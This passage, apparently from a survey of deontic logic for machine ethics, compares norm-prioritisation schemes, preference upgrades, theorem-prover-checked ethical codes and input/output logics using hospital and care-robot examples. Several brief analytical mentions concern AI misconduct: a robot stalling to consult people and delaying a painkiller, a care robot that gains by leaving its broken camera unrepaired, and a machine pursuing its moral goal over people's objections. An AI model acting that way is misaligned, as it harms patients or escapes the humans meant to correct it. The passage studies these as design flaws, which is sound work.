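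The best argument for trade-offs comes from choices under uncertainty. Suppose a delivery trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of injuring somebody, and staying in the garage carries none. A robot that puts avoiding injury strictly first never makes the trip, however valuable the delivery. It uses utility only to break ties, and when every option carries a slightly different risk, ties almost never occur, so utility almost never affects its choice. If an injury lowers ideality by 1, a robot that weighs morality against utility makes the trip when the expected gain is more than *κ*/1,000,000. A defender of strict priority could have the robot ignore risks below some threshold, but then a fleet could make a million such trips, each below the threshold, and probably injure someone.

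An agent that makes trade-offs also considers how much is at stake. Suppose a robot ought to return a trolley by noon, but being a minute late would save an hour's repair work. A social robot would still return it on time. If preventing damage were also a norm, ranked above punctuality, somebody would have to weigh the two in advance by deciding how much damage justifies how much delay.

On the other hand, an agent that trades morality off against utility will violate a norm if the reward is large enough. In the cooperation game, let *T* be the reward for defecting on a cooperator, so far 3. With Lorini's fairness measure, an agent cooperates with a cooperator only if its sensitivity is above (*T* − 2)/2. An agent with sensitivity 1 therefore cooperates when *T* is below 4 and defects when it is above 4. Anyone who can raise the reward, or set the weights on the robot's goals, can make it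 violate a norm. No reward will make a social agent do so, so its partner doesn't need to know what others have offered it.

Weighing also needs a common scale, which is hard to justify. Multiplying all the second agent's utilities by ten gives it 20 for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection and 30 for exploiting its partner. The worse-off agent's utility stays the same in every outcome, but the second agent now needs a sensitivity above 5 to cooperate, instead of 1/2, even though only the units have changed. Sun's social agent needs only the order of its own utilities, so a change of units doesn't affect it.

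These arguments support giving strict priority to a short list of prohibitions that an agent can be certain of obeying, such as not opening a patient's files. They support trade-offs for duties that an agent can fulfil to a greater or lesser degree, or with higher or lower probability. Most duties of a robot that moves around a hospital are of the second kind.

### Commands that reorder outcomes

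Strict priority can also be formalized by treating a duty as an operation on a ranking. Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu's *On the Two Faces of Deontics* follows Hansson in starting from a betterness ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes in which the best ones determine what is obligatory. It then examines how commands and new laws change the ordering.

The basic operation, radical upgrade by *x*, puts every outcome where *x* holds above every outcome where it doesn't, and keeps the order within each group. A conservative upgrade moves only the best outcomes where *x* holds to the top and leaves the others where they were. Suppose the hospital robot ranks its options by utility and somebody tells it to go slowly. The slow options are those worth 1 and 0.

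| | Ranking by utility, best first |
|---|---|
| Before the command | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| After a radical upgrade | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
| After a conservative upgrade | 1, 3, 2, 0 |

After either upgrade, the robot now takes the corridor slowly. If the corridor is closed, it can only take the other route, fast (2) or slowly (0). It still goes slowly after the radical upgrade but goes fast after the conservative one, because the conservative upgrade raised only the best way of obeying the command.

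A suggestion is a weaker operation. In *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, van Benthem and Liu (2007) illustrate it with a friend who says "Let's take a trip!" The suggestion removes any preference for staying at home over the trip but adds nothing. Someone who was indifferent now prefers the trip, while someone who preferred to stay at home can no longer compare the two. A suggestion to go slowly would therefore leave the robot with two separate rankings, 3 above 2 and 1 above 0, and no way to choose between fast and slow.

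Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, derives the same operation from values. In that logic, one outcome is at least as good as another if it satisfies every value that the other satisfies. When an agent acquires a new value, its preferences change exactly as they would after a suggestion. The values have no weights, so the logic does not yet include the trade-offs of the guilt model. Lorini leaves weighted values for later work.

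In Sun's terms, obligations come from the lawgiver's ranking, while an agent's choices come from its own. Van Benthem and Liu note in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change* that the two rankings coincide only when an agent's duties match its inclinations. If we read obligations from a selfish agent's own ranking, we would have to conclude that it ought to do whatever it likes best.

### Deriving the types from upgrades

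Sun's preference rules are upgrades of the agent's own ranking. Start with the ranking by utility, and let *N* be the statement "my strategy is not prohibited". After a radical upgrade by *N*, the agent strictly prefers outcome *s*′ to *s* in just two cases:

1. *N* holds in *s*′ but not in *s*.
2. *N* holds in both or in neither, and *u*(*s*′) > *u*(*s*).

This is the definition of the negatively impartial type, since a strategy is negatively permitted exactly when it is not prohibited. Replacing *N* with *P* ("my strategy is positively permitted") gives the positively impartial type.

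I assume for simplicity that permissions rank below obligations, as in Sun and Robaldo's paper. The social type then takes three radical upgrades. They upgrade the utility ranking first by *N*, then by "my status is at least positively permitted", and then by *M*, "my strategy is mandatory". Each statement is stricter than the one before, so a higher-status outcome satisfies every statement that a lower-status outcome does, and at least one more. Any upgrade that separates the two puts the higher-status outcome on top, and no upgrade reverses this. Outcomes with equal status satisfy the same statements, so they keep their order by utility. The final ranking orders outcomes by status first and then by utility, which defines the social type.

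For the hospital robot the steps look like this:

| | Ranking by utility, best first | Type reached |
|---|---|---|
| Utility alone | 3, 2, 1, 0 | amoral |
| Upgrade by "not prohibited" | 2, 1, 0, 3 | negatively impartial |
| Upgrade by "at least positively permitted" | 1, 2, 0, 3 | |
| Upgrade by "mandatory" | 1, 2, 0, 3 | social |

The final upgrade changes nothing here because no strategy is mandatory. If permissions can outrank obligations, a strategy that the obligations forbid can still have a status above prohibited, so the first statement must be "my status is above prohibited".

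The moral type results from the same three upgrades if the agent starts indifferent between all outcomes. The selfish type results from upgrading the moral agent's ranking by "my utility is at least 1", then "at least 2", and so on through the possible values. The selfish agent therefore ranks outcomes by utility first and uses status to break ties.

Adding a bonus to the utility of every outcome where *N* holds produces the same ranking as a radical upgrade if the bonus is larger than the whole range of utilities. A smaller bonus produces a trade-off between *N* and utility. In their 2007 paper, van Benthem and Liu mention numerical "utility update" as a possible extension of their logic.

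### Priority graphs

A priority graph contains the reasons behind an ordering of outcomes, which the ordering itself leaves out. The graph is a finite set of properties, some of which may rank above others. Outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every property that *y* has and *x* lacks, *x* has some higher-ranked property that *y* lacks. If the properties are ranked in a single line, the agent compares two outcomes by the highest-ranked property on which they differ, which gives a lexicographic ordering. Van Benthem and Liu show that every reflexive and transitive ordering comes from some priority graph, and that putting a new property at the top of the graph has the same effect as a radical upgrade by that property.

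The properties can be the norms themselves instead of the grades of Sun's strategies. John's norms, in order, are "go", "if you go, tell" and "if you stay, don't tell". They rank his options just as Hansson's ordering did, while Sun's grades only separate the best option from the rest. If John is selfish and wants to stay at home, he can put that desire before these norms. He will then stay without telling his neighbours to expect him.

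This approach also gives the right answer to Hansen's party puzzle. In descending order of rank, your mother tells you not to both drink and drive, your friend tells you to drive, and an acquaintance tells you to drink. Only driving without drinking satisfies the top two norms, so you ought to drive and refuse the drink. Sun and Robaldo's logic and BOID gave this full answer only after your mother's instruction was reworded.

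The method succeeds because it treats "if you drink, don't drive" as a plain if-then statement, which also implies "if you drive, don't drink". Such reversals are sometimes unwanted. When the household robot isn't cooking, the method implies from "if Ann comes, cook" that Ann ought not to come. The four input/output operations avoid this conclusion.

Permissions fit less well. Van Benthem and colleagues add an explicit permission to kill in self-defence below the ban on killing: "if you kill, do it in self-defence." Not killing is still best, killing in self-defence comes next, and other killing is worst. They reject replacing the ban with a weaker one as too radical. For the ambulance at a red light, though, the weaker ban seems right. If the original ban stays, stopping still ranks above driving on in an emergency, so an ambulance that puts the law first waits at the light.

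A graph can also leave two properties unranked. In an example from van Benthem and colleagues, two legal codes forbid murder, but one requires that any murder be gentle and the other that it be quick, and no murder can be both. Merging the codes side by side keeps only the comparisons on which they agree. Not murdering is still best, but gentle and quick murder become incomparable. This is a reasonable way to represent a dilemma, though it doesn't determine which code the murderer should follow.

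### New norms and repealed norms

Sun's preference change happens once, with a fixed set of norms. If a norm is added later, the agent has to start again. An upgrade instead changes the agent's current ranking, so commands can be applied one after another. Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of a law that at first only forbids murder, and so ranks all murders equally. A later command, "if you murder, murder gently", ranks gentle murders above the others. A new code containing both rules from the start produces the same ranking.

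Usually the order of arrival matters. A radical upgrade puts the newest command above all earlier ones, whoever gave it. If your mother speaks first at the party, then your friend, then the acquaintance, three radical upgrades leave "drink" on top and "drive" next, and the best outcome is to drink and drive. Had they spoken in the opposite order, you would drive sober. An agent that takes orders from several people therefore needs a priority graph, where it can insert each command at the rank of the person who gave it. (The three upgrades that produce the social type can come in any order, but only because each statement implies the weaker ones.)

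Repealing a rule is harder. Suppose the hospital robot is negatively impartial and ranks its options 2, 1, 0, 3 because speeding in the corridor is prohibited. The hospital then lifts that rule and forbids speeding on the other route. A radical upgrade for the new rule gives 1, 0, 3, 2, so the robot drives slowly along the corridor even though it may now speed there, because the old rule still shapes its ranking. Starting again from utility with only the new rule gives 3, 1, 0, 2, and the robot speeds down the corridor.

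No operation on the ranking alone can fix this in general. A robot that simply liked the fast corridor least would also have the ranking 2, 1, 0, 3 under the old rule, and lifting the rule should not change its ranking. Van Benthem and Liu point out that deleting the top property of a priority graph has no counterpart among operations on orderings. An agent whose norms can lapse must therefore store the norms and their ranks along with the ranking they produce, as Sun's agents do.

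## Agents built on a chosen ethical theory and checked by theorem provers

The types described so far determine how much an agent's norms count, but not what the norms require, so a social agent with cruel norms acts cruelly. Other researchers define an agent by the moral theory or ethical code its designer gives it, and use logic to make sure the agent applies it correctly.

### Acting only with a proof of permission

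A theorem prover is a program that searches for formal proofs. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that a robot should act only if a prover can derive from its ethical code that the action is permissible. The code can be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a mixture, such as a utilitarian rule for dosing painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. The prover also needs general truths about time and action, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan.

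Their main argument for proof is that testing alone can't establish trust. A robot may pass every trial and still fail in the next case, but a valid proof with true premises rules out that failure.

Sun's negatively impartial agent accepts any action that its norms don't forbid. Here the robot needs a proof that an action is allowed, so it won't take an action the code doesn't cover. This is safer, but the code has to classify every basic action, even opening a door. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults people. In an intensive care unit, this can harm a patient by delaying a painkiller.

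### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two robots. The first looks after a patient on life support who will probably recover. It could end the life support without authorisation to provide organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. The second looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug, and could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

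The best outcome is that neither robot does this. Delaying the drug alone is bad, ending life support alone is very bad, and doing both is worst. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | What it requires | Outcome if the robots obey |
|---|---|---|
| J | End the life support | very bad or worst |
| J* | End the life support and delay the drug | worst |
| O | Don't delay the drug | best or very bad |
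| O* | Don't delay the drug and don't end the life support | best |

J and O each leave one robot's conduct open, so each allows two outcomes. Only O* guarantees the best one. (Under O, the rule about provable permission should still keep the first robot from ending the life support, because nothing in O permits it. The comparison of codes assumes only that the robots fulfil their duties.)

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, later formalised the case in standard deontic logic. Their prover shows that O* leads to the best outcome by refuting the opposite:

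1. O* makes it obligatory not to end the life support and obligatory not to delay the drug, so the robots do neither in any ideal world.
2. The evaluation of outcomes also holds in every ideal world, so every ideal world has the best outcome.
3. Suppose that some other outcome were permitted. Then some ideal world would lack the best outcome, which contradicts step 2.

The prover, Hyper, needed 2.6 seconds, and a rival program, Pellet, took about as long.

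Strictly, this proves that the best outcome is obligatory, not that it will happen. To get from what the robots ought to do to what they will do, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, meaning those they are obliged to be obliged to fulfil. An engineer can try to build a robot that satisfies this assumption, but can't make the people working with it do so.

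Bringsjord and colleagues concede that people will sometimes break their obligations, and they retell the neighbours puzzle with a surgeon who ought to operate and doesn't. This case causes a contradiction in standard deontic logic. The contradiction would be disastrous for a robot that acts on proofs of permission, because its prover could use it to show that any action is permissible, including ending the life support.

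The choice of code also depends on which outcome the overseers have already labelled best, a judgement they make without a prover. They pick O* because it leads to that outcome. If they thought it best to sacrifice one person to save five, the same method would lead them to combine J with O.

### One dilemma and eight principles

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object that many earlier programs store moral verdicts instead of working them out. One such program hard-codes the claim that a certain action counts as intentional killing. Their system has four parts. An action model simulates what happens, and a causal model traces which events each action brings about. A theory of the Good assigns values to those events, and a theory of the Right decides which actions are permissible. A designer can replace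 any part and keep the others.

They test it on a doctor with three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma has a catch. Thirty of its 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

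Berreby and colleagues ran eight principles with two theories of the Good. In one, an event is good if it displays helpfulness, so a cure counts as 1, a death as −1 and no change as 0. In the other, an event is good if it affects people without violating their right to life. This table lists the treatments that each principle permits:

| Principle | Good = helpfulness | Good = right to life |
|---|---|---|
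| No purely harmful actions | all | all |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Costs must not exceed benefits | Beta, Gamma | all |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all | all |
| Ban on killing | none | none |
| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | none | none |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Act utilitarianism permits only the action with the best total consequences, so a utilitarian agent's choice depends on how consequences are scored. If they are scored by helpfulness, the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma, and the agent chooses Gamma, the treatment with the most deaths. If they are scored by the right to life, a patient who stays ill counts as much as one who recovers. The totals are then 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, and the agent chooses Alpha, which has the fewest deaths.

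The doctrine of double effect allows some actions with both good and bad effects, but not if the bad effect is the means to the good one. Gamma violates this condition because the deaths supply the organs. Alpha fails under helpfulness because it kills more people than it cures.

Rule utilitarianism judges an action by the total consequences of the rule it falls under. It permits everything here because the designer put all three treatments under one rule, "uncertain cures", whose total is positive. If each treatment had its own rule, Alpha would fail under helpfulness.

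The system doesn't determine which principle to follow, or what the doctor should do when a principle permits none of the options. Treating nobody would satisfy the ban on killing, but it isn't one of the options.

### Three designs for the ant and the grasshopper

A designer also has to consider how each theory works when built into an agent. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) compares consequentialist, rule-following and virtue-based agents using Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, an agent can play or work, and working produces more food than the agent needs. In winter, an agent that played will die unless one that worked gives it food, and an agent that gives food away misses a feast.

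The consequentialist agent searches possible futures and scores them, as a chess program does. If only pleasure counted, it might well play, so Bench-Capon ranks basic needs such as food above higher ones such as play. The rule-following agent must not play in summer and must not feed those who did. Its designer can enforce these rules by removing forbidden actions from its options, but then the agent can never break a rule, even when it should.

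The virtue-based agent collects arguments for and against each action and decides between them by ranking its own needs against those of others. Putting its own play above somebody else's food, for example, would be selfish.

All three agents work in summer. All three may also refuse to feed a player in winter, since Bench-Capon cites simulations in which norms collapse if nobody punishes violations. They come apart when something happens that the designer didn't foresee. Suppose the grasshopper turns up with a gun and demands food:

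- The consequentialist ant has no gun in its model of the world. It refuses and gets shot, so by its own theory it made the wrong choice, though perhaps an excusable one.
- The rule-following ant also refuses and gets shot, but it did the right thing, because it kept the rules.
- The virtue-based ant can treat the threat as a new argument and hand over the food.

Bench-Capon recommends rules for small systems whose designer can foresee every situation, such as online auctions. Consequentialism suits larger but still well-defined problems, and virtue ethics suits problems the designer can't fully describe. A virtue-based agent can also give the most understandable excuses, because it can cite the values it preferred instead of reporting that it obeyed its rules or maximised its utility.

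However, the virtue-based ant seems to survive because it is open to new information, not because of its virtues. A consequentialist ant that updated its model after a threat would also hand over the food. Bench-Capon also points out that an agent that accepts arguments from others can be deceived.

### Testing an agent's reasons for consistency

A rule-following agent needs a source of rules. Immanuel Kant's first version of the categorical imperative provides a test for rules rather than a list of them. Under this test, an agent may act only on a principle that it can also will to be a universal law.

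Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, turn this into a test for machine instructions. They respond to Anderson and Anderson, whose system learns principles from the intuitions of ethicists. In one case, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. Anderson and Anderson score the benefit as 1 and respect for the patient's autonomy as 2, so the system does not notify the supervisor.

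Hooker and Kim object that such weights don't generalise. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 people by having an innocent manager jailed. The weight on her autonomy would have to exceed 10,000 to forbid this, but a weight of 2 would be enough if only one person benefited. The importance of her autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people stand to gain from violating it.

In their own approach, an action comes with reasons, and the two together form an action plan, *C* ⇒ *A*: "if conditions *C* hold, do *A*." An agent *a* may act on the plan only if

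◇P(*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "it is not irrational to believe that". So the agent must be able to believe that, if everybody with the same reasons acted the same way, its reasons could still hold and it could still act on them.

A thief might steal a watch because they want one and can get away with it. If everybody with these reasons stole watches, shops would lock the watches up and install cameras. The thief could then no longer get away with it, so the plan would fail.

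An agent could cheat the test by describing its reasons very narrowly. For example, an ambulance driver might use the siren to get through traffic to an appointment with the boss. Few drivers are late for their boss in traffic that bad, so everyone in that situation could do the same without the city cracking down. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasoning. This driver would also use the siren to collect the children from day care, so the real reason is that it's important to be on time, and a plan based on that reason fails the test.

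The agent's plans must also not interfere with other people's action plans. Pulling you off an empty road violates your autonomy, but pulling you out of the path of a car doesn't, because you planned to cross only if no car was coming. Among the actions that pass both tests, the agent must take one that maximises total expected utility. In the medicine case, notifying the supervisor doesn't stop the patient from doing anything, so it passes, and it is the right choice because it has higher utility. This procedure resembles Sun's negatively impartial type, which first excludes prohibited options and then maximises utility, although Sun's agent maximises only its own utility.

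The requirement of generality works better for people than for machines. If a programmer writes the siren rule only for appointments with the boss, the ambulance won't use the siren for anything else, so the narrow description is true of it. Hooker and Kim avoid this problem by treating the programmer as the agent and applying the test to the programmer's reasons for writing the rule. But the program doesn't contain those reasons, so a prover can't check them by examining the program.

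### A proof about a false promise

Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) gives a full logic for a similar test. The test applies to an action together with its purpose, and checks whether the action would still achieve that purpose if everybody with the same purpose acted that way. For instance, Karli wants travel money and plans to get it from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The proof that her plan fails the test uses three background facts: somebody else wants travel money too, a promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

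1. Karli wills a world where everybody who wants travel money makes a false promise to repay.
2. Somebody else wants travel money, so that world contains false promises. No lender believes a promise, and promising brings in no money.
3. Karli also wills to carry out her own plan in that world, so she wills that her promise does bring in money.
4. She therefore wills a contradiction, and the plan is impermissible.

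The method can distinguish similar acts with different purposes. Cutting someone open to save their life still works if every surgeon does it, so the method permits surgery without a special exception to a ban on harm.

However, the fact about lenders is much too strong, because it implies that nobody believes any promise after a single false promise anywhere. Step 2 would then apply to the actual world, and even an honest promise to repay would fail the test. Thomas Powers had already noted in 2006 that promising survives occasional lies and that the usual quantifiers, "all" and "some", can't express this. Olson acknowledges Powers's point and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

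### Swapping the logic with LogiKEy

The designer of each of these projects commits to a particular logic, but standard deontic logic cannot fully express some ethical codes. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that even Asimov's ban on harming humans has to cover every state of affairs that would injure somebody. A formula for the ban therefore has to generalise over propositions as well as over robots and people.

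Higher-order logic can do this because it allows statements about all propositions, properties and functions. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) uses it as a common language for defining deontic logics. The paper's framework, LogiKEy, is the closest existing tool for choosing an agent's logic in the way Sun and Robaldo envisage.

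The method is to write the meaning of each operator as a definition. A proposition becomes a function that is true or false at each world. If *Rwv* means that *v* is an ideal alternative to *w*, the obligation operator is

O = λ*p*. λ*w*. ∀*v*(*Rwv* → *pv*)

The symbol λ marks the inputs, here a proposition *p* and a world *w*. The rest of the definition is the usual condition that *p* holds in every ideal alternative to *w*. Adding the assumption that every world has an ideal alternative gives standard deontic logic, and a prover can then derive axiom D. The designer can try a different logic with the same provers by changing the definition. Benzmüller and colleagues do this for a system by Lennart Åqvist, which follows Hansson in basing conditional obligations on a ranking of worlds.

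A designer could use this to compare logics on the neighbours puzzle. A prover will find the contradiction in the most literal translation of the four sentences into standard deontic logic. If the sentences are translated into Åqvist's system instead, a model finder, which looks for a situation where all of them are true, can show that they are consistent.

LogiKEy divides the work into three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and the applications. If an application gives an absurd result, the designer can revise the theory or the logic. The goal is a reasoner that checks the actions a robot's planner suggests before the robot carries them out. Benzmüller and colleagues tried the method on European data protection law and on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency.

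A mistake in the definition of a logic would make every proof that uses it unreliable. Benzmüller and colleagues therefore require a proof that the embedding is faithful, meaning that it makes exactly the same formulas valid as the original logic. They have such proofs for standard deontic logic and Åqvist's system. Input/output logic is harder because its obligations come from a procedure rather than from truth at worlds. In 2019 they reported only initial experiments with out1 and out2. Embedding Sun's agents would also require the ranking of norms and the six preference rules.

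Researchers still use the LogiKEy framework. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) treats each logic as a replaceable module to check language models' reasoning, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) applies the framework in teaching.

### Norms under uncertainty

Designers may be unsure which moral principles are right. Farjami (2024), in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning*, argues that a machine should be able to represent this uncertainty, since one certain of its moral goal may pursue it even when people object. Farjami extends LogiKEy with versions of input/output logic that keep different viewpoints separate.

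In the original logic, the agent may combine all its inputs and derive whatever follows from them together. The main change in Farjami's versions is that the agent derives only what follows from each input separately, so conflicting inputs no longer imply everything.

Suppose a nursing robot ought to give a painkiller if the patient has a fever, ought to give it if the patient has a headache, and ought not to give it if the patient has both. Its inputs are "fever" and "headache". Under the original out1, the robot both ought to give the painkiller and ought not to, and this contradiction makes everything obligatory. In Farjami's counterpart, the robot never combines the two inputs, so the third norm doesn't apply and it ought to give the painkiller.

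This makes sense if the inputs are rival accounts that nobody should merge. But if the patient really has both symptoms, the robot has ignored the norm written for this case. The designer can prevent that by entering "fever and headache" as a single statement. The robot then has two conflicting duties, but no other duties follow from the conflict.

Farjami also defines versions that let the agent combine obligations from the same input. These can handle Horty's case of Smith and national service, which depends on combining two obligations. But if one input triggers two contradictory duties, combining them makes everything obligatory again. None of these versions can settle every decision by norms alone, and Farjami then adds preferences.

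### Errors that a proof can't catch

The standard objection to all this work is that a proof guarantees only that its conclusion follows from the formulas. The proof can be valid even if the formulas misrepresent the moral theory or the world.

For example, Berreby and colleagues' Kantian rule forbids any action that affects anybody in a way that isn't its aim. The doctor aims to cure, so the rule forbids any treatment that leaves even one patient unchanged, however many it cures. But it permits a murder that affects only the victim, because the victim's death is the aim. Berreby and colleagues call this only one of many possible translations of the principle, and they plan to represent intentions better.

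The published code for their double-effect rule contains a smaller error. The rule looks up a verdict named "benefitsCosts", but in the rule that computes it, the verdict is named "benCosts". As written, the code would never apply the condition about proportion, and Alpha would pass under helpfulness. Their results list Alpha as impermissible, so the program they ran presumably used matching names.

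LogiKEy addresses this through experiment. A designer can use a model finder to search for a situation in which somebody commits a murder and the code permits it, and then repair the code. This should expose the fault in the Kantian rule within moments, but only if the designer thinks to run that search. The method makes testing much more powerful, but testing is still necessary, which weakens the contrast Bringsjord and colleagues draw between proof and trials.

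Hooker and Kim reply that their principles leave only matters of fact to human judgement. But the programmer also has to decide how to describe an action, and a description can be true and still be the wrong one to use. Olson's example is a murder described as destroying "a collection of cells". Under that description, the murder might well pass the test.

Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their method is useless where nobody can formulate an ethical code, and they urge engineers not to deploy robots in life-or-death situations unless experts can express the governing principles in clear English. That is a sensible minimum, but it wouldn't have prevented the faulty Kantian rule, because Kant's principle was already available in clear English and the error arose in translating it into code.

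## What the choice of logic changes and what it costs to compute

Sun and Robaldo (2015) give each ethical type its own logic and its own preference rule, whereas Sun's thesis uses the same logic for all six types. If the logic is part of an agent's character, the thesis leaves that part out. One way to test whether it is would be to keep the preference rule fixed and change only the logic.

### A care robot with a broken camera

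A care robot ought to stay in the room if its patient is alone, and it ought to stay if the patient is not alone. Its camera has failed, so it doesn't know whether the patient is alone. It controls only whether it stays, and leaving to recharge has a utility of 1 for it. The robot is social, so it compares normative status first and uses utility to break ties.

Under out1, a norm applies only if its condition follows from the facts. Neither "alone" nor "not alone" follows from them, so the robot has no duty to stay. Staying and leaving are both negatively permitted, and the robot leaves because leaving is worth more. Under out2, which reasons by cases, one of the two norms applies in every possible situation, so staying is mandatory and the robot stays.

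The out1 robot leaves when it doesn't know whether the patient is alone, although it would stay if it knew either way. It gains by not finding out, so it would have a reason to leave its camera broken.

Chaining, where one duty triggers another, can also change what a social robot does. Suppose a robot ought to call the nurse if the patient falls, and ought to unlock the door if it calls the nurse. The robot assigns a value of 1 to leaving the door locked. When the patient falls, the robot calls the nurse but leaves the door locked under out1 and out2, which don't allow chaining. Under out3, it calls the nurse and unlocks the door.

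| Logic | Camera broken | Patient has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| out1 | leaves | calls, door locked |
| out2 | stays | calls, door locked |
| out3 | leaves | calls and unlocks |
| out4 | stays | calls and unlocks |

An agent can manage without chaining more easily than without reasoning by cases. Once the robot has called, the call is a fact, so if it works out its duties again, it will unlock the door under any of the four logics. Working out its duties again doesn't help the robot with the broken camera, because it still doesn't know whether the patient is alone.

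### Weak logics and amoral agents

The logic therefore affects behaviour even when the preference rule stays the same. It doesn't follow that weaker logics suit less moral agents, although the 2015 pairing implies they do. Sun and Robaldo give their amoral agent out1, the weakest logic, because the agent wants as few obligations as possible. But this agent, which the thesis calls selfish, considers normative status only when utilities tie, so its behaviour depends least on its logic. With the broken camera, it leaves under all four logics.

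A weaker logic doesn't always produce fewer duties. In Hansen's party example, prioritised out1 yields duties to drive and to drink, while the stronger prioritised out3 yields only a duty to drive. Out3 reveals a conflict among the three norms, and resolving it removes the duty to drink. An agent that wanted as few obligations as possible would be better off with out3 here.

Sun and Robaldo's other reason is that moral agents tend to accept slightly debatable rules of inference. But their amoral agent accepts one too, because all four logics contain the rule for weakening the output, which leads to Ross's paradox about the letter. (As Pigozzi and van der Torre note, logicians usually treat the paradox as a side effect of how ordinary language uses "or".)

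Reasoning by cases can also make an agent behave worse. Suppose a patient has one of two infections, each needing a different drug, and the wrong drug is dangerous. The robot doesn't know which infection the patient has. Under out2, it ought to give one drug or the other, so giving neither is prohibited and a social robot has to guess. Under out1, it has no such duty and may wait for a test. A designer who uses out2 can prevent the guess by adding a higher-ranked norm against giving either drug before the test, but must foresee the problem. Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about trapped miners.

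The thesis uses one logic for all types, which has the advantage that agents agree about what counts as a violation. Under the 2015 pairing, leaving the room with a broken camera is prohibited for a negatively impartial robot, which uses out2, but permitted for a positively impartial one, which uses out3. The hospital would have to know a robot's type to tell whether it had broken the rules.

Sun isn't entirely consistent about whether different types of agent use different logics. They do in the introduction to the thesis's chapter on ethical agents, but the definitions all use prioritised out1. That logic is easy to explain but a poor choice for a real robot. With it, the thesis's social agent leaves the patient when the camera fails, and drinks and drives at the party because doing both is mandatory.

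As the case of Ann and Ben suggested, an agent's logic reflects how well it understands its duties, not how much it cares about them. The treatment of conflicts is a partial exception. *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* (Sun and Robaldo, 2017) gives the example of a dinner host who ought to invite Bob if they invite Alice. Inviting Bob creates a duty to invite Carol, and inviting Carol creates a duty not to invite Alice.

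The host has already invited Alice, so the three norms can't all be in force. Under out3 there are three maximal subsets of norms consistent with the facts. One yields duties to invite Bob and Carol, another yields only the duty to invite Bob, and the third yields no duties. A cautious host, who accepts only what all three yield, has no further duties, while a bold host ought to invite both Bob and Carol.

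These two hosts understand the norms equally well, but the bold one is more scrupulous, which looks like a character trait. But a bold agent can acquire duties it can't fulfil together, such as keeping both promises to the twins.

### An order inside the logic

In Sun's model, a designer can change the logic without changing the preference rule, because the agent derives its duties before it considers its utilities. This isn't possible in BOID, because the order of its components affects which duties the agent derives.

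Whether an agent's logic and its ethical type are separate choices depends on the architecture. In BOID, the type affects which duties the agent derives. If John wants to stay at home, for example, a selfish agent in his place derives a duty not to tell the neighbours it is coming, while a social agent derives a duty to tell them. Two of Sun's agents that share a logic always derive the same duties, even if their types differ.

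### Imperative, default and defeasible logic

*Norm-based deontic logic for access control, some computational results* (Sun, Zhao and Robaldo, 2017) lists three logics with explicit norms besides input/output logic: Jörg Hansen's imperative logic, John Horty's deontic default logic, and the defeasible deontic logic of Guido Governatori and colleagues.

In Hansen's logic, the agent goes through its norms from the highest rank down. It rewrites each norm as a plain if-then statement, and keeps the norm if this statement is consistent with the facts and with the statements it has already kept. If the ranking leaves the order of some norms open, the agent repeats the procedure for every possible order and accepts only the duties that all of them yield. At the party it works like this:

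1. Your mother's norm becomes "if you drink, you don't drive". The agent keeps it.
2. Your friend's norm becomes "if you are at the party, you drive". The agent keeps this too. You are at the party, so the two statements imply that you drive and don't drink.
3. The acquaintance's norm becomes "if you are at the party, you drink". This contradicts the previous result, so the agent drops it.

The agent then applies out1 to the norms it has kept and concludes that you ought to drive. Sun and colleagues read this as a duty to drive and not drink. But only the duty to drive strictly follows, because the agent uses the if-then statements to select norms, not to derive duties.

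The consistency test includes the facts, which helps with the earlier case of the fever and the missing appointment. The agent keeps the higher-ranked norm that a visit to the doctor requires an appointment. It drops the norm about going to the doctor with a fever because, with the first norm kept, going would contradict the facts. Going is therefore not mandatory, although it is under Sun's own definitions.

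Horty treats norms as defaults, which are reasons that other reasons can defeat. The agent looks for a set of norms that supports itself. A norm belongs to the set if and only if the facts and the set's own conclusions trigger it and do not contradict it, and no higher-ranked norms defeat it.

At the party, the only such set contains your mother's norm and the acquaintance's. Nobody has told you not to drink, so nothing defeats the acquaintance's norm. Drinking triggers your mother's norm, which defeats your friend's, so you ought to drink and not drive.

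| Logic | Duties at the party |
|---|---|
| Prioritised out1 | drive, drink |
| Prioritised out3 | drive |
| Hansen's imperative logic | drive |
| Horty's default logic | drink, don't drive |

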